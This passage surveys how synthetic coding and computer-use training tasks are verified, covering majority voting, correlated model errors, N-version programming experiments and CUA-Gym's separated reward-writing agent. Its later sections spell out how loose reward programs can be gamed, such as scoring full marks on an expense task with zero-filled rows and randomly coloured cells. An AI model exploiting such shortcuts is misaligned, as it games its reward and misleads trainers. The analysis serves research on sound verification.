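The builders then choose one solution per task as training material. They sort the tests by input file size, divide them into four equal groups and weight the groups from 1 to 4, so that tests with larger inputs count more. They choose the solution with the highest weighted score on half of the tests, then use the other half, without weights, as a check. In the strict version of the procedure, they discard the task if a different solution scores highest on the second half. This guards against choosing a solution that won by luck on one half, but not against a mistake that most solutions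 share, because the expected outputs in both halves come from the same vote.

Wu and colleagues tested the vote on 500 problems from TACO with known answers, using 20 tests per problem and solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

| Solutions per problem | Voted outputs that were right | Chosen solutions that passed all 20 true tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.39% | 84.2% |
| 8 | 94.73% | 85.0% |
| 16 | 95.13% | 85.8% |

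With eight solutions, 5.27% of the voted outputs were wrong. The chosen solutions failed an average of 7.85% of the true tests, which the paper reports as their error rate. However, 15% of the chosen solutions failed at least one true test and were therefore wrong.

Going from 4 to 16 solutions removed only about an eighth of the wrong outputs. On problems from the contest site CodeChef, accuracy stayed at 92.80%. More votes help when errors are scattered, so many of the remaining errors are probably shared by the solutions. In a separate comparison on 500 TACO problems, replacing two of four DeepSeek-R1 solutions with two by Qwen3-235B raised accuracy from 89.91% to 92.55%. But 89.91% is well below the 94.39% that four DeepSeek-R1 solutions achieved in the other test. The paper does not explain this gap, which is about six times the gain from going from 4 to 16 solutions.

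*DuET* (2026) varies the method instead of the model. It runs generated programs and also has a language model work through pseudocode step by step to predict the output. It then combines the two kinds of prediction in a weighted vote that takes into account how well the predictions of each kind agree with one another.

### Where the vote goes wrong on synthetic tasks

Invented problems may be less clear than the well-tested ones in TACO, so people also checked 150 of Wu and colleagues' synthetic tasks. They judged 90.0% to be well defined, but the voted outputs and the chosen solutions were each wrong for 12.7% of tasks. These figures count tasks, so they are not directly comparable with the 5.27% figure, which counts individual outputs.

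For 94% of the wrong labels, the task asked for a function without specifying what a complete program should read and print, and the expected outputs were empty. Presumably most of the candidate programs defined the function and printed nothing, so their outputs matched. Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects such tests. A simple rule can catch empty outputs, but it would not catch a plausible wrong number that most solutions had printed.

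The paper's example of a bad case concerns the trained model's reasoning, not the labels. As the model runs out of space, it gives up on deriving an answer and starts translating what it describes as a known accepted C++ solution into Python. A solver that did the same during the vote would add little independent evidence.

Choosing the test inputs on which solutions agree most often can produce less accurate tests. On CodeContests problems, Wu and colleagues compared inputs that a model wrote directly with inputs from a generator program. Solutions agreed more often on the directly written inputs (82.0% against 78.8%), but known correct solutions passed only 77.4% of the resulting tests, compared with 87.9% of the tests from the generator.

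Input quality also affected *rStar-Coder*. The inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly never exceeded a size of 1,000. A model trained on data from the generator's inputs scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, than one trained on data from GPT-4o's inputs (44.6% against 42.9%).

Even with these errors, choosing solutions by vote was better than not checking them. A model that Wu and colleagues trained on 64,000 chosen solutions scored 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, while one trained on unchecked solutions scored 47.0%. Voting on solutions for 200,000 tasks required 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million program runs.

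### Using the winning program to remove bad tests

To vote on outputs, the builder must already have sensible inputs and be able to run every solution on them. In ordinary software, a test is often a short piece of code that sets up a situation, calls a function and asserts something about the result, and any of these parts can be wrong. *Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to find such faulty tests.

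The ConVerTest system has a model write test outlines that leave out the expected result. The model completes each outline several times, and the system keeps the most frequent version. Separately, the model drafts solutions, asks itself questions about each draft and revises it if the answers reveal a mistake. The system groups the solutions with the square-root score from Chen and colleagues, takes a program from the winning group and discards every test that this program fails.

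The researchers tried this with three models on two sets of Python problems, BigCodeBench-Hard and Less Basic Python Problems (LBPP). They counted a test as valid if the human-written reference solution passed it, but they did not use that solution in the filtering.

| Model and benchmark | Valid when written in one step | Valid after voting on completions | Valid after cross-checking | Share of valid tests kept |
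|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench-Hard | 62% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-5 mini, BigCodeBench-Hard | 61% | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| Gemma, BigCodeBench-Hard | 35% | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Coder, LBPP | 54% | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-5 mini, LBPP | 70% | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemma, LBPP | 38% | 53% | 84% | 89% |

Cross-checking raised the share of valid tests from 51–77% to 84–91%. It helped most where the original tests were worst. Gemma, a small Google model, started far behind the other models and ended close to them. The filtered tests were nearly as thorough as the originals. The share of program lines they run and the share of deliberately introduced bugs they catch each fell by at most two percentage points.

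But 9% to 16% of the remaining tests were invalid. If 10% of tests are invalid and the errors are independent, about two in three suites of ten tests would contain at least one invalid test. The errors may cluster, because the filter relies on one chosen program. If that program is wrong, the filter keeps tests that share its mistake and removes correct tests that would reveal it.

Taherkhani and colleagues also examined 100 invalid tests. The most common fault (28%) was that the test expected something the task had not asked for. For example, a test might require a function to sort a list in place when the task only asks it to return a sorted list. Another 19% used a library or function incorrectly, and 12% came from ambiguous or incomplete task descriptions. Cross-checking is good at catching invented requirements, because a program written separately from the test is unlikely to satisfy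 them. It is less good at catching errors caused by ambiguity, because the test and the program can both be based on the same misreading of the task, as in the sorting problem with the first and last numbers.

### Trusted examples as anchors

Agreement is safer if at least some tests come from a source other than the model. Contest problems usually include one to three sample inputs with correct outputs. *BACE* (Silva and Perera, 2026) uses these samples as fixed points, called anchors, in a system that solves problems by repeatedly rewriting both programs and tests.

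The system estimates the chance that each program and each generated test is correct, starting at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) for all of them. Running a program on a test changes the odds for both, by an amount that depends on the current estimate for the other. Each update is Bayesian. It multiplies the odds that a program or test is correct by how many times more likely the result would be if it were correct than if it were wrong.

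Silva and Perera assume that a wrong program passes a sample test 20% of the time, while a correct program always passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the program is correct by 1/0.2 = 5, which raises the estimated probability from 20% to 56%. A failure reduces it to zero. A new generated test changes the odds much less. With the paper's settings, a pass multiplies them by about 1.17 and a failure by about 0.95. Once the estimated probability that a generated test is correct has risen to 90%, a pass multiplies the program's odds by 4.4 and a failure divides them by almost nine. The system can also shrink each update to avoid settling on an answer too early.

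The order of the updates also matters. The anchors change the estimates for the programs before the programs change the estimates for the generated tests, so programs that agree with one another but fail a sample input cannot make the tests they pass credible. If the estimate for a program falls below about 5%, its passing a test lowers the estimate for that test. In the scoring method of Chen and colleagues, by contrast, a large enough group of wrong programs always ranks first.

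On 37 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b solved 26.1% with a single attempt. Choosing among several programs using only the anchors gave 29.7%, and adding generated tests gave 33.3%. Repeatedly rewriting the programs using only the anchors gave 41.4%, which rose to 44.1% with a fixed set of generated tests and to 49.6% when the system also rewrote the tests. Most of the improvement came from rewriting programs. The benefit of generated tests is uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. No experiment removed the anchors, so their contribution was not measured.

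*ExeCRE* (2026) also replaces equal votes with estimates of reliability, but it does not use anchors in the update. It scores each program by how consistently its outputs agree with those of other programs across many inputs. It is related to the Dawid–Skene method, which statisticians use to combine the judgements of unreliable annotators. It can give less weight to an erratic program, but if most programs consistently make the same mistake, they can look reliable.

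Anchors are harder to obtain for synthetic training data than for contest problems. If a model invents the problem and also writes the sample outputs, those outputs can be wrong like any other generated test, so someone would have to check them. This is much less work than writing a reference solution, but at one minute per problem, checking one small example for each of the 380,560 synthetic problems in *rStar-Coder* would still take more than 6,300 hours.

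## Why separate agents make the same mistakes

Voting on outputs works best when wrong programs disagree. Engineers of safety-critical systems once relied on such disagreement. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. Supporters argued that the versions could also test each other. If two programs gave the same output, testers would accept it as correct instead of working out the right answer for thousands of inputs. Builders of synthetic training data use agreement in the same way.

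### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the project with each other. Each student received 15 inputs with the correct outputs, and each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not all filter out the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

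If version i fails a share pᵢ of the tests and failures are independent, the chance that at least two versions fail the same test is

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that no version fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. Over a million tests, this comes to about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Yet the programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

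More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this using the angle at one of the points, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot one of the two cases. One of their programs failed 231 tests because of this, and another failed 37, all of which the first program also failed.

Programs can also fail on the same inputs without containing the same bug. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that apparently different errors caused such failures because some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution.

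### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's methods, saying that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming casual. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, described a stricter process with isolation rules for the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. His group's experiment used six programs in six languages, and only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 removed before acceptance.

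In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their critics had counted identical faults instead of cases where programs failed together, and had never tested for independence. By then, a NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had confirmed their result. They added that the UCLA group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, so the group's six programs had nearly the same design. Agreement between such similar programs is weak evidence that they are correct.

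After acceptance, testing uncovered five more faults in the UCLA programs, two of them identical. The sample is small, but it fits the original paper's suggestion that testing removes individual slips more easily than shared misconceptions. Knight and Leveson also suspected that people who write tests tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If so, a separate test writer offers less protection than it seems to.

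Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. Joseph's objection is stronger for training data than it was for missiles. A dataset builder can discard a task when the outputs differ, so only matching errors put wrong labels into the training set.

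### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models. The agents wrote 69 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
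| Failures per million tests, average program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures per million tests, average vote among three programs | about 40 | 131 |
| Tests that at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable, but voting improved them much less. Even the drop from an average of 387 failed tests to 131 came largely from outvoting one program that failed 10,469. The other 47 failed an average of 173.

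Most groups of three (68%) never failed. The others failed 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419, so one shared mistake probably explains nearly all of their failures. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

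This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several companies' agents. In 87 cases, two programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. But none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed a test.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Separate agents often run on the same underlying model with different instructions, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Varying the prompt may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites Wu et al. (2024), who found that a model's outputs remained too similar even when the prompts or sampling settings changed. Models with different names can also be nearly the same. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers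 knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Models from different companies also learn from similar text. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, but in the first set accuracy mattered more. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors overlapped. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same pattern using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

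These comparisons probably overstate the effect of training data, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others to any reader. The answer key can also be wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, but some answers were marked wrong only because the test was flawed.

An ambiguous task statement can mislead agents that have nothing else in common. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults, seven of which appeared in several programs. Five of the seven were easy to catch with proper testing. The other two were hard to catch, and both were caused by ambiguities in the specification.

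Careful revision does not always remove such ambiguities. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the faults shared by their programs came from the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' failures to an ambiguity in the same document. The specification does not define which of two methods a program should use to measure an angle. The methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but can differ under the limited-precision comparisons that the specification requires.

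Separate agents can also make the same mistake because they were given the same documents or templates. Suppose both agents get a template that lists dates as day/month, but the spreadsheet in the task uses month/day. The solution and the check will then agree on the wrong dates. Replacing one of the models would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the text that both agents read. The same problem can arise in HardTests, where the generator prompt includes the validator's code.

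A language model that supplies the reference answers can also misgrade candidates that don't share its mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underestimated stronger models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. So a model in training that becomes better than its verifier may lose reward for correct answers.

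### Nine judges with two effective votes

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping votes contain. Suppose n judges are about equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. The share of judges who are wrong then varies from item to item as much as it would with

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

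independent judges. For nine judges with r = 0.44, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise the number above 1/r, which is about 2.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine models from seven families overlap. For each of 1,000 items, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. On a separate task, where the models chose the better of two responses, they were equivalent to 2.0 votes.

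A majority vote of the judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 items; they were right on 90.9% of these and gave the same wrong answer on the other 29. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

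Some of this overlap comes from the items themselves, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagree on. But differences in difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% to 34% of the gap, depending on the dataset and method. Human annotators did better, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. These tasks involve judging language, though, and programs that run on many inputs have more chances to produce different results.

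### When all solvers misread the same tasks

A builder also needs to know how many wrong labels are accepted at a given level of overlap in the agents' errors. In the earlier example, each of five solvers gave the right output 40% of the time and the same wrong output 30% of the time, for instance because of a shared misreading. About a third of the accepted labels were wrong.

There, each solver falls for the misreading independently. Suppose instead that 30% of the task statements are misleading and every solver misreads them in the same way. To be right 40% of the time overall, each solver must be right on 57% of the remaining tasks. The individual error rates are the same as before, but the votes turn out differently:

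| Solvers | How misreadings occur | Correct majority | Wrong majority | Accepted labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Independently | 32% | 16% | 34% |
| 15 | Independently | 21% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | All on the same tasks | 44% | 30% | 40% |
| 15 | All on the same tasks | 50% | 30% | 38% |

When solvers misread tasks independently, adding solvers lowers the share of wrong labels, but the builder keeps fewer tasks. When all the solvers misread the same tasks, the builder accepts a wrong label for 30% of tasks no matter how many solvers vote. With five solvers, the agreement rate is 74% when the misreadings coincide and 48% when they are independent, even though a larger share of the labels is wrong when they coincide.

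### Tests that miss human bugs

Shared blind spots also affect test inputs, even when a trusted program supplies the outputs. LiveCodeBench, for example, uses reference solutions for the outputs but has a language model produce the inputs. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, which rejected 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

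Ma and colleagues also found that tests based mainly on model-generated data miss far more bugs in human programs than in model-written ones. When they mapped the errors by similarity, the models' errors clustered tightly while the human errors were widely scattered. They conclude that models test for the kinds of mistakes that models make. The gap may also arise because human contestants usually test their programs before submitting them, which could leave bugs that are harder to find.

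These tests are not reliable even for the kinds of bugs that models write, since models also wrote the programs that LeetCode rejected. This matters for training because models write the solutions being tested.

More tests of the same kind help less and less. If each test catches a given bug with probability p and the tests' successes have correlation r, Ma and colleagues estimate that the chance of catching the bug levels off at

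1 − (1 − p)^(1/r)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the detection rate never exceeds about 89%, because even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 tests with random inputs caught 82.85% of wrong human submissions, and each additional test was already adding less.

### How much the remedies help

The most common remedy is to use models from different families, as CUA-Gym does in its voting. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured its effect on pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

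p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and r is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Switching to a different family and reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but halving the second model's error rate lowers it to 6.3%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from pairing models of different families among 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.36 for same-family pairs to 0.26 for different-family pairs, and joint acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a builder would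 do better to measure particular pairs than to choose by family.

Among the strongest models, using judges from different companies may not make their errors less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on a preference benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. The error correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07. The open-weight judges were less accurate, but a weaker judge can still add independent evidence. In X-Coder, mixing two model families removed only about a quarter of the wrong outputs chosen by voting.

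Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But two models that consistently get the comparison backwards pass this check, and so would two agents that consistently misread a task.

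Human bugs add information that models lack. In SAGA, the system that Ma and colleagues built, a language model studies ten correct human solutions and pairs of submissions in which a contestant first failed and then succeeded. It then writes scripts that generate test inputs. The researchers compared versions of the system on 270 recent contest problems, with 50 tests per problem:

| Source of test inputs | Wrong human submissions caught | Problems on which the tests caught every wrong submission |
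|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA with correct human solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA with failed and corrected pairs only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| Full SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

The full SAGA system caught about half of the wrong submissions that random inputs missed, but on two thirds of the problems, at least one wrong submission still passed. SAGA also needs an archive of human attempts, which does not exist for a newly invented task.

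Trusted examples work for new tasks, but only if they include inputs that trigger the mistake. The programs in both N-version experiments passed 200 tests with trusted outputs and still shared mistakes. The most widespread mistake among the agents' programs seems to have affected 419 inputs in a million, and 200 random tests have only an 8% chance of revealing a mistake that rare. One example with three points almost in a line could reveal the circle mistake, but someone has to think of testing that case.

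Researchers can also use trusted answers for the tasks where voting is least reliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model's majority answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH-500 and 73% of those in the 2024 AIME, a harder math contest. Another study used majority answers as training rewards. Trusted labels for 20% of the problems kept training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

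## Keeping the agent that builds a task apart from the agent that scores it

Two models trained on similar text will share some mistakes however the pipeline is designed, but its designer can choose what each agent sees of the other's work. That choice matters most when no human-written program or answer exists and agents have to invent the whole task.

In the simplest design, one agent writes both the task and the functions that evaluate it. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes "self-challenging" methods that work this way, in which a challenger agent tries out the available tools before proposing both. If the agent misunderstands a tool, the task and the evaluation will probably contain the same misunderstanding, and running one against the other won't reveal it.

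Wang and colleagues, who built CUA-Gym, saw a second problem with this design. When one agent builds the finished state of a task and also writes the reward program, the program tends to check the steps the agent took instead of the result. For example, if the agent sorted a table using an extra column, its program might check for that column. They therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents, with an information barrier that keeps the agent writing the reward program from seeing how the other built the solution.

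### How CUA-Gym builds a task

Each task starts with an instruction, such as "pad the employee IDs with leading zeros so that they always have five digits". The agent that writes the instruction also writes a context note of at least 300 characters, describing the files the task needs, the correct outcome and any other information the scoring program requires. Three more agents then do the remaining work.

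The Generator reads the instruction, the context note and a guidance file for the application. It writes two scripts and runs each on its own virtual machine. One script creates the starting state, here a spreadsheet with five IDs in column A and only a heading in column B. The other creates the finished state, with the right formulas in column B.

The Discriminator reads the same three texts but cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder. It can inspect both virtual machines through a read-only interface. It writes the reward program, which gives a score between 0 and 1 with partial credit, and runs it on both machines.

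The Orchestrator writes no scripts. It starts the other two agents, keeps their folders separate and accepts the task only if five conditions hold:

1. The script for the starting state runs without errors.
2. The script for the finished state runs without errors.
3. The reward program gives the finished state a score of 1.
4. The reward program gives the starting state a score of 0.
5. The reward program contains none of six forbidden patterns.

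An automatic scan looks for the forbidden patterns, which are signs of a check that doesn't test anything. They include setting a "verified" flag to true without computing it and giving points just because a file exists.

If a condition fails, the Discriminator writes a report and the Generator revises its scripts. In one task, the agent has to add an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario to a workbook. The Generator accidentally gave both scenarios the pessimistic figures, so the finished state scored only 0.65. The report listed the five figures the optimistic scenario should contain, and the task passed in the second round. The Orchestrator discards any task that still fails after five rounds. Wang and colleagues set this limit because most tasks that reach it have ambiguous or impossible instructions, which no change to the scripts can fix.

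### The vote and the trial attempts

The tasks that pass then go through two filters. In the first, language models from different families vote on whether each task is consistent, feasible and clear, and whether its reward program looks easy to exploit. They can suggest a better instruction but cannot change the states or the reward program. They are supposed to reject any task that needs such changes.

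In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times as a "teacher". The reward program and a visual judge both score every attempt. The judge is a model that compares a screenshot of the final state with a checklist drawn from the instruction. The two methods can catch different mistakes, since the reward program can read the contents of a file and the judge may detect a missing axis label that the program doesn't check for.

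The builders then compare the average score from the program with the average from the judge:

- If both averages are between 0 and 1 and close to each other, the task stays.
- If both are 0, the task may be impossible, and the builders remove it.
- If both are 1 from the first attempt, the task may be trivial, and the builders keep fewer tasks of this kind.
- If the averages differ too much, the Discriminator gets the task back and revises the reward program. After two failed revisions, the builders drop the task.

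Comparing averages is a good way to find a verifier that fails every solution, because the judge will usually pass some of the attempts. But it can hide disagreement about individual attempts. Suppose the teacher makes four attempts, and the verifier passes only the first two while the judge passes only the last two. Both averages are 0.5, so the task stays, even though the verifier and the judge disagree about every attempt.

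The vote removed about 3,100 tasks, and the trial attempts removed another 1,278 that the teacher either never solved or solved too easily. This left 32,112 tasks, about 88% of those that met the five conditions. The paper doesn't report how often the program and the judge disagreed, which would be better evidence of the reward programs' quality.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $0.11 per task for the language models and $0.32 for the virtual machines, compared with the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted. The language-model figure assumes about 15,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, which almost certainly excludes the teacher's attempts, since each can involve dozens of screenshots.

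### A wrong result with a perfect score

The third and fourth conditions test the reward program on only two states, a correct solution and an untouched spreadsheet, which is the easiest wrong solution to detect. Most of the mistakes a model makes in training fall between these two.

Wang and colleagues print the reward program for the employee IDs. It gives 0.4 points if the first formula begins with the function TEXT, contains five zeros in a row and refers to the right cell. The other four formulas earn up to 0.3 points for using the same function and zeros, and another 0.3 points depend on whether all five formulas refer to the right cells. The table shows how these rules score four versions of column B, with the result for an employee whose ID is 42.

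| Formula in column B | Result for ID 42 | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting state) | – | No | 0 |
| =TEXT(A2,"00000") (finished state) | 00042 | Yes | 1 |
| =TEXT(A2,"000000") | 000042 | No | 1 |
| =IF(A2="","",TEXT(A2,"00000")) | 00042 | Yes | 0.3 |

The program meets both conditions, but it gives full marks to a formula that pads the IDs to six digits, because a string of six zeros contains a string of five. It gives only 0.3 to a correct formula that leaves the cell blank when there is no ID, because that formula begins with IF. It also never checks column A, so an agent that deleted all the IDs after entering the formulas would still score 1.

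This kind of mistake may not matter much here, since padding to six digits is no easier than padding to five. It matters more when the program fails to check the laborious part of a task. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has to copy 50 expenses in six currencies from a PDF into a spreadsheet. It must then recalculate the dollar amounts, mark in yellow any row where the PDF's amount is off by more than a cent, and add a summary sheet with a pie chart.

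The reward program for this task checks that there are about 50 rows, that the formulas contain a multiplication sign or the function ABS, and that exactly six rows are yellow. It doesn't check which six rows are yellow or compare any amount in the spreadsheet with the PDF. An agent could get full marks by typing the headings, filling 50 rows with zeros, adding the two columns of formulas, colouring six rows at random, and adding the summary sheet and the chart. Reinforcement learning rewards shortcuts like this whenever the model tries them.

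The two filters may not catch the problem either. The teacher's attempts reveal it only if the teacher takes the shortcut, and a capable teacher trying to do the task properly probably won't. Even then, the visual judge would have to notice the wrong amounts in a screenshot, which usually shows only part of a long table. The voters could find the flaw by reading the program, but they evidently let it through, since this task is in the released dataset.

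### Which errors get past the barrier

The barrier hides the Generator's scripts, but errors can reach both agents in other ways.

The context note is probably the most important one. It states the correct outcome, sometimes down to the number a particular cell should contain, so the Generator and the Discriminator take much of the result from the same source, even though they work separately on how to build and check it. If the agent that wrote the note added up a column wrongly, the Generator may put the wrong total in the finished state and the Discriminator may require it. All five conditions would still hold, and the reward program would fail every model that did the sum correctly.

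The guidance file can spread errors too. It contains templates for the setup scripts, patterns for the reward program, and a list of "bitter lessons" from earlier failures. One spreadsheet lesson is that the showDropDown setting has to be false for a drop-down arrow to appear. This is useful because either agent might otherwise get it backwards, but a wrong lesson would mislead both agents, like the shared date template in the earlier example. A language model researched each application and wrote the first draft of its guidance file. The builders added lessons when the same failure kept appearing in the rejection logs, but an error that makes the two agents agree never appears in those logs.

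The Discriminator can also inspect the finished state, so it can adapt its program to whatever the Generator built. Its instructions are to work from the task description, but its program must give the finished state a score of 1.

In two of the printed examples, details seem to have passed between the agent that builds the task and the agent that scores it. The expense task requires a file called global_expenses.xlsx, but the Generator's finished state contains a file named after the task's internal code. The reward program looks for that name first and the requested name second, so the finished state gets full marks even though it doesn't match the instruction. This doesn't harm models in training, because the program also accepts the requested name.

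In the other example, the reward program may reject good work. The agent has to turn the results of a Slack poll into a slide deck, and the instruction gives no file name. The program gives a score of 0 unless the deck is on the desktop under the name feature_priority_q2.pptx, which the Generator also used. The task passed the filters, so the name may appear in one of the Slack messages that the paper leaves out. If it doesn't, the program fails even a good deck saved under a different name.

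The Generator cannot read the reward program, but it does read the Discriminator's reports. When the finished state scores less than 1, the Generator's prompt instructs it to "fix golden_patch to match what the reward expects", where the golden patch is the script that builds the finished state. This is the right response if the Generator made the mistake, as in the task with the two scenarios. But if the Discriminator misread the instruction, the Generator changes a correct finished state into a wrong one, and the conditions then hold. Agreement after several rounds is therefore weaker evidence than agreement in the first round, because by then the Generator has read what the Discriminator expects.

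Both agents and the teacher run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so all three may misread an instruction in the same way. Only the vote uses models from other families.

### What the training results show

Wang and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models on CUA-Gym tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, the smaller model improved from 54.5% to 62.1% and the larger one from 62.2% to 72.6%. The smaller model scored about 53% after imitating the teacher's successful attempts, so its improvement came from the reinforcement learning stage, in which the reward programs scored its attempts. Training on more tasks also gave better results, with a set of 12,000 tasks outperforming sets of 1,400 and 3,000 throughout training.

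The generated programs must be right often enough to be useful, since the models also improved on tasks that other people wrote and scored. The gains were smaller on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, where the smaller model rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one from 54.0% to 56.0%. The largest training runs used only one random seed each, so some of the improvement could be luck, but a ten-point gain probably isn't.

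The paper doesn't show how much of this is due to the barrier, because it reports no experiment that removes the barrier and no human audit of the reward programs. Wang and colleagues treat the smooth training curves as a test of the barrier, because rewards that a model can exploit often make training unstable. But smooth curves could equally result from the scan, the vote or the trial attempts, and training can look smooth even while a model learns to exploit a few tasks.

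The closest the paper comes to a comparison is its account of early prototypes in which the Discriminator could read the Generator's scripts. In those prototypes, the Discriminator wrote programs that set a flag to true without checking anything or gave points for an empty file. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, and the scan now rejects both patterns with or without a barrier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the barrier and the scan together do not rule out checks that are too loose. They also note that the programs check only the final state, so a model that destroys a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that edits it carefully.

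A direct test would cost little compared with the training runs. Developers could generate the same few hundred tasks with and without the barrier between the two agents, collect attempts by several models, and have people judge a sample of those attempts. Until someone does this, the case for the barrier rests on a plausible argument and a few anecdotes.

### Adding deliberately wrong results

One remedy for the two-state problem is to test the reward program on more wrong states. *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks across several online services. In a typical task, the agent books a flight and a hotel, then reserves a restaurant that fits the arrival time and the hotel's location.

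CrossEnv first plans and carries out a sequence of actions that solves the task. It then derives the instruction and the scoring rules from the goal and the recorded results. To test the rules, it creates negative cases by leaving out an action or changing a value, all of which the rules should reject. In the employee ID task, a wrong value such as 000042 would have exposed the flaw in the reward program, but only if someone had thought of adding a zero.

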